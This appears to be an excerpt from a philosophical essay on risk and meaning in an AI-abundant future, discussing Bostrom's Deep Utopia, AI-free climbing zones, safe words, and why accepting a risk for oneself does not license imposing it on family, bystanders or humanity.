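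Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that the problem goes beyond work. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could put knowledge directly into their brains, so even self-improvement would take no effort. Bostrom replies, in part, that such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that people could still love what is good even if they no longer produced it. He also thinks an AI could design challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose.

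Real wins could still be possible in such a world because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out, climbers could keep refusing the easy way up. The reviewer is less confident about sports in which a computer could predict every result from the athletes' genes and training. A weightlifter who knew exactly how much she would lift next year might not feel there was anything left to try.

According to the review, Bostrom mentions almost in passing that people could set aside zones where the AI's rescuers are absent and death is real. Someone would have arranged the danger, but a fall there would kill a climber as surely as one on a mountain today. Being needed is harder to arrange. A woman who carries her injured friend down from a peak in the zone really does save his life, but he needed her only because the rescuers had agreed to stay away.

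The reviewer also asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse in the zone and, as she is dying, shouts that she regrets her choice. One answer is to agree beforehand on a safe word that brings the rescuers back. But a safe word would also reduce the risk she chose to take. If nine in ten otherwise fatal accidents left her time to use it, and she always did, her chance of dying would fall from one in 200 to one in 2,000.

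Without a safe word, an AI that could hear a dying woman would have to ignore her because of something she said when she was safe and comfortable. She may have had little idea of what dying would be like. But she may also have foreseen that she would panic and asked the AI not to listen. An AI that is unsure should rescue her. If the rescue goes against her considered wishes, she can complain afterwards and plan another climb, but nobody can undo wrongly leaving her to die.

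But if climbers know that the AI will always respond to a shout, those who want a climb where nobody would come to help can't have one. The zone could instead be a place where no AI is listening. Then no AI would have to refuse a plea, though whoever set up the zone would still share responsibility for the deaths there. Visitors would need to understand before entering that nobody would come, as sailors did when they crossed oceans before radio.

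### Why accepting a risk does not permit imposing it

A climber can accept the risk of a deadly fall for herself, but not on anyone else's behalf. If her death would be as bad for her family as for her, the unprotected climb is worth 59.5 in total, compared with 99.5 for the climb above a net. That doesn't mean the AI should force the net on her, since parents may also choose dangerous jobs. But the AI should not treat her child as having agreed to the risk, and it could tell her honestly what her death would mean for the child.

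Bystanders have even less reason to accept the danger. On Ebert and Robertson's view, risk is valuable mainly when a person takes it on and overcomes it competently. A walker on the path below who might be hit by a stone the climber dislodges does neither. For him, the danger is like the lottery, so even philosophers who value danger in climbing have no reason to think it improves his walk.

An AI that serves one person faithfully can still endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the limit because its passenger hates to be late, putting everyone else on the road at risk. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic might meet this condition, because pedestrians also benefit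 from ambulances and deliveries, but making roads more dangerous so that drivers felt more alive would not meet it.

The number of people an AI serves also matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that decisions millions of people now make separately could in effect pass to a few companies. A climber who misjudges how much danger is good for her may die, but if a developer makes a similar mistake in a system with a billion users, and it adds a one-in-a-million chance of death to each user's year, about a thousand more people will die every year. An AI also should not leave people ill to give others a worthwhile challenge, as Yudkowsky's exception for cancer suggests.

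A risk to all of humanity is worse still. If 200 climbers each take a separate one in 200 chance of death, one will die on average, and the others can learn from the accident. If they instead share a single one in 200 chance of all dying together, the average number of deaths is the same, but a disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Nobody can opt out of a danger to everyone on Earth, and people not yet born can't be asked to accept it. Scheffler's argument about oak trees also applies here. A climber who accepts the risk of a deadly fall still has reason to reject the same odds for humanity, because much of what she does seems worthwhile to her only if other people outlive her.
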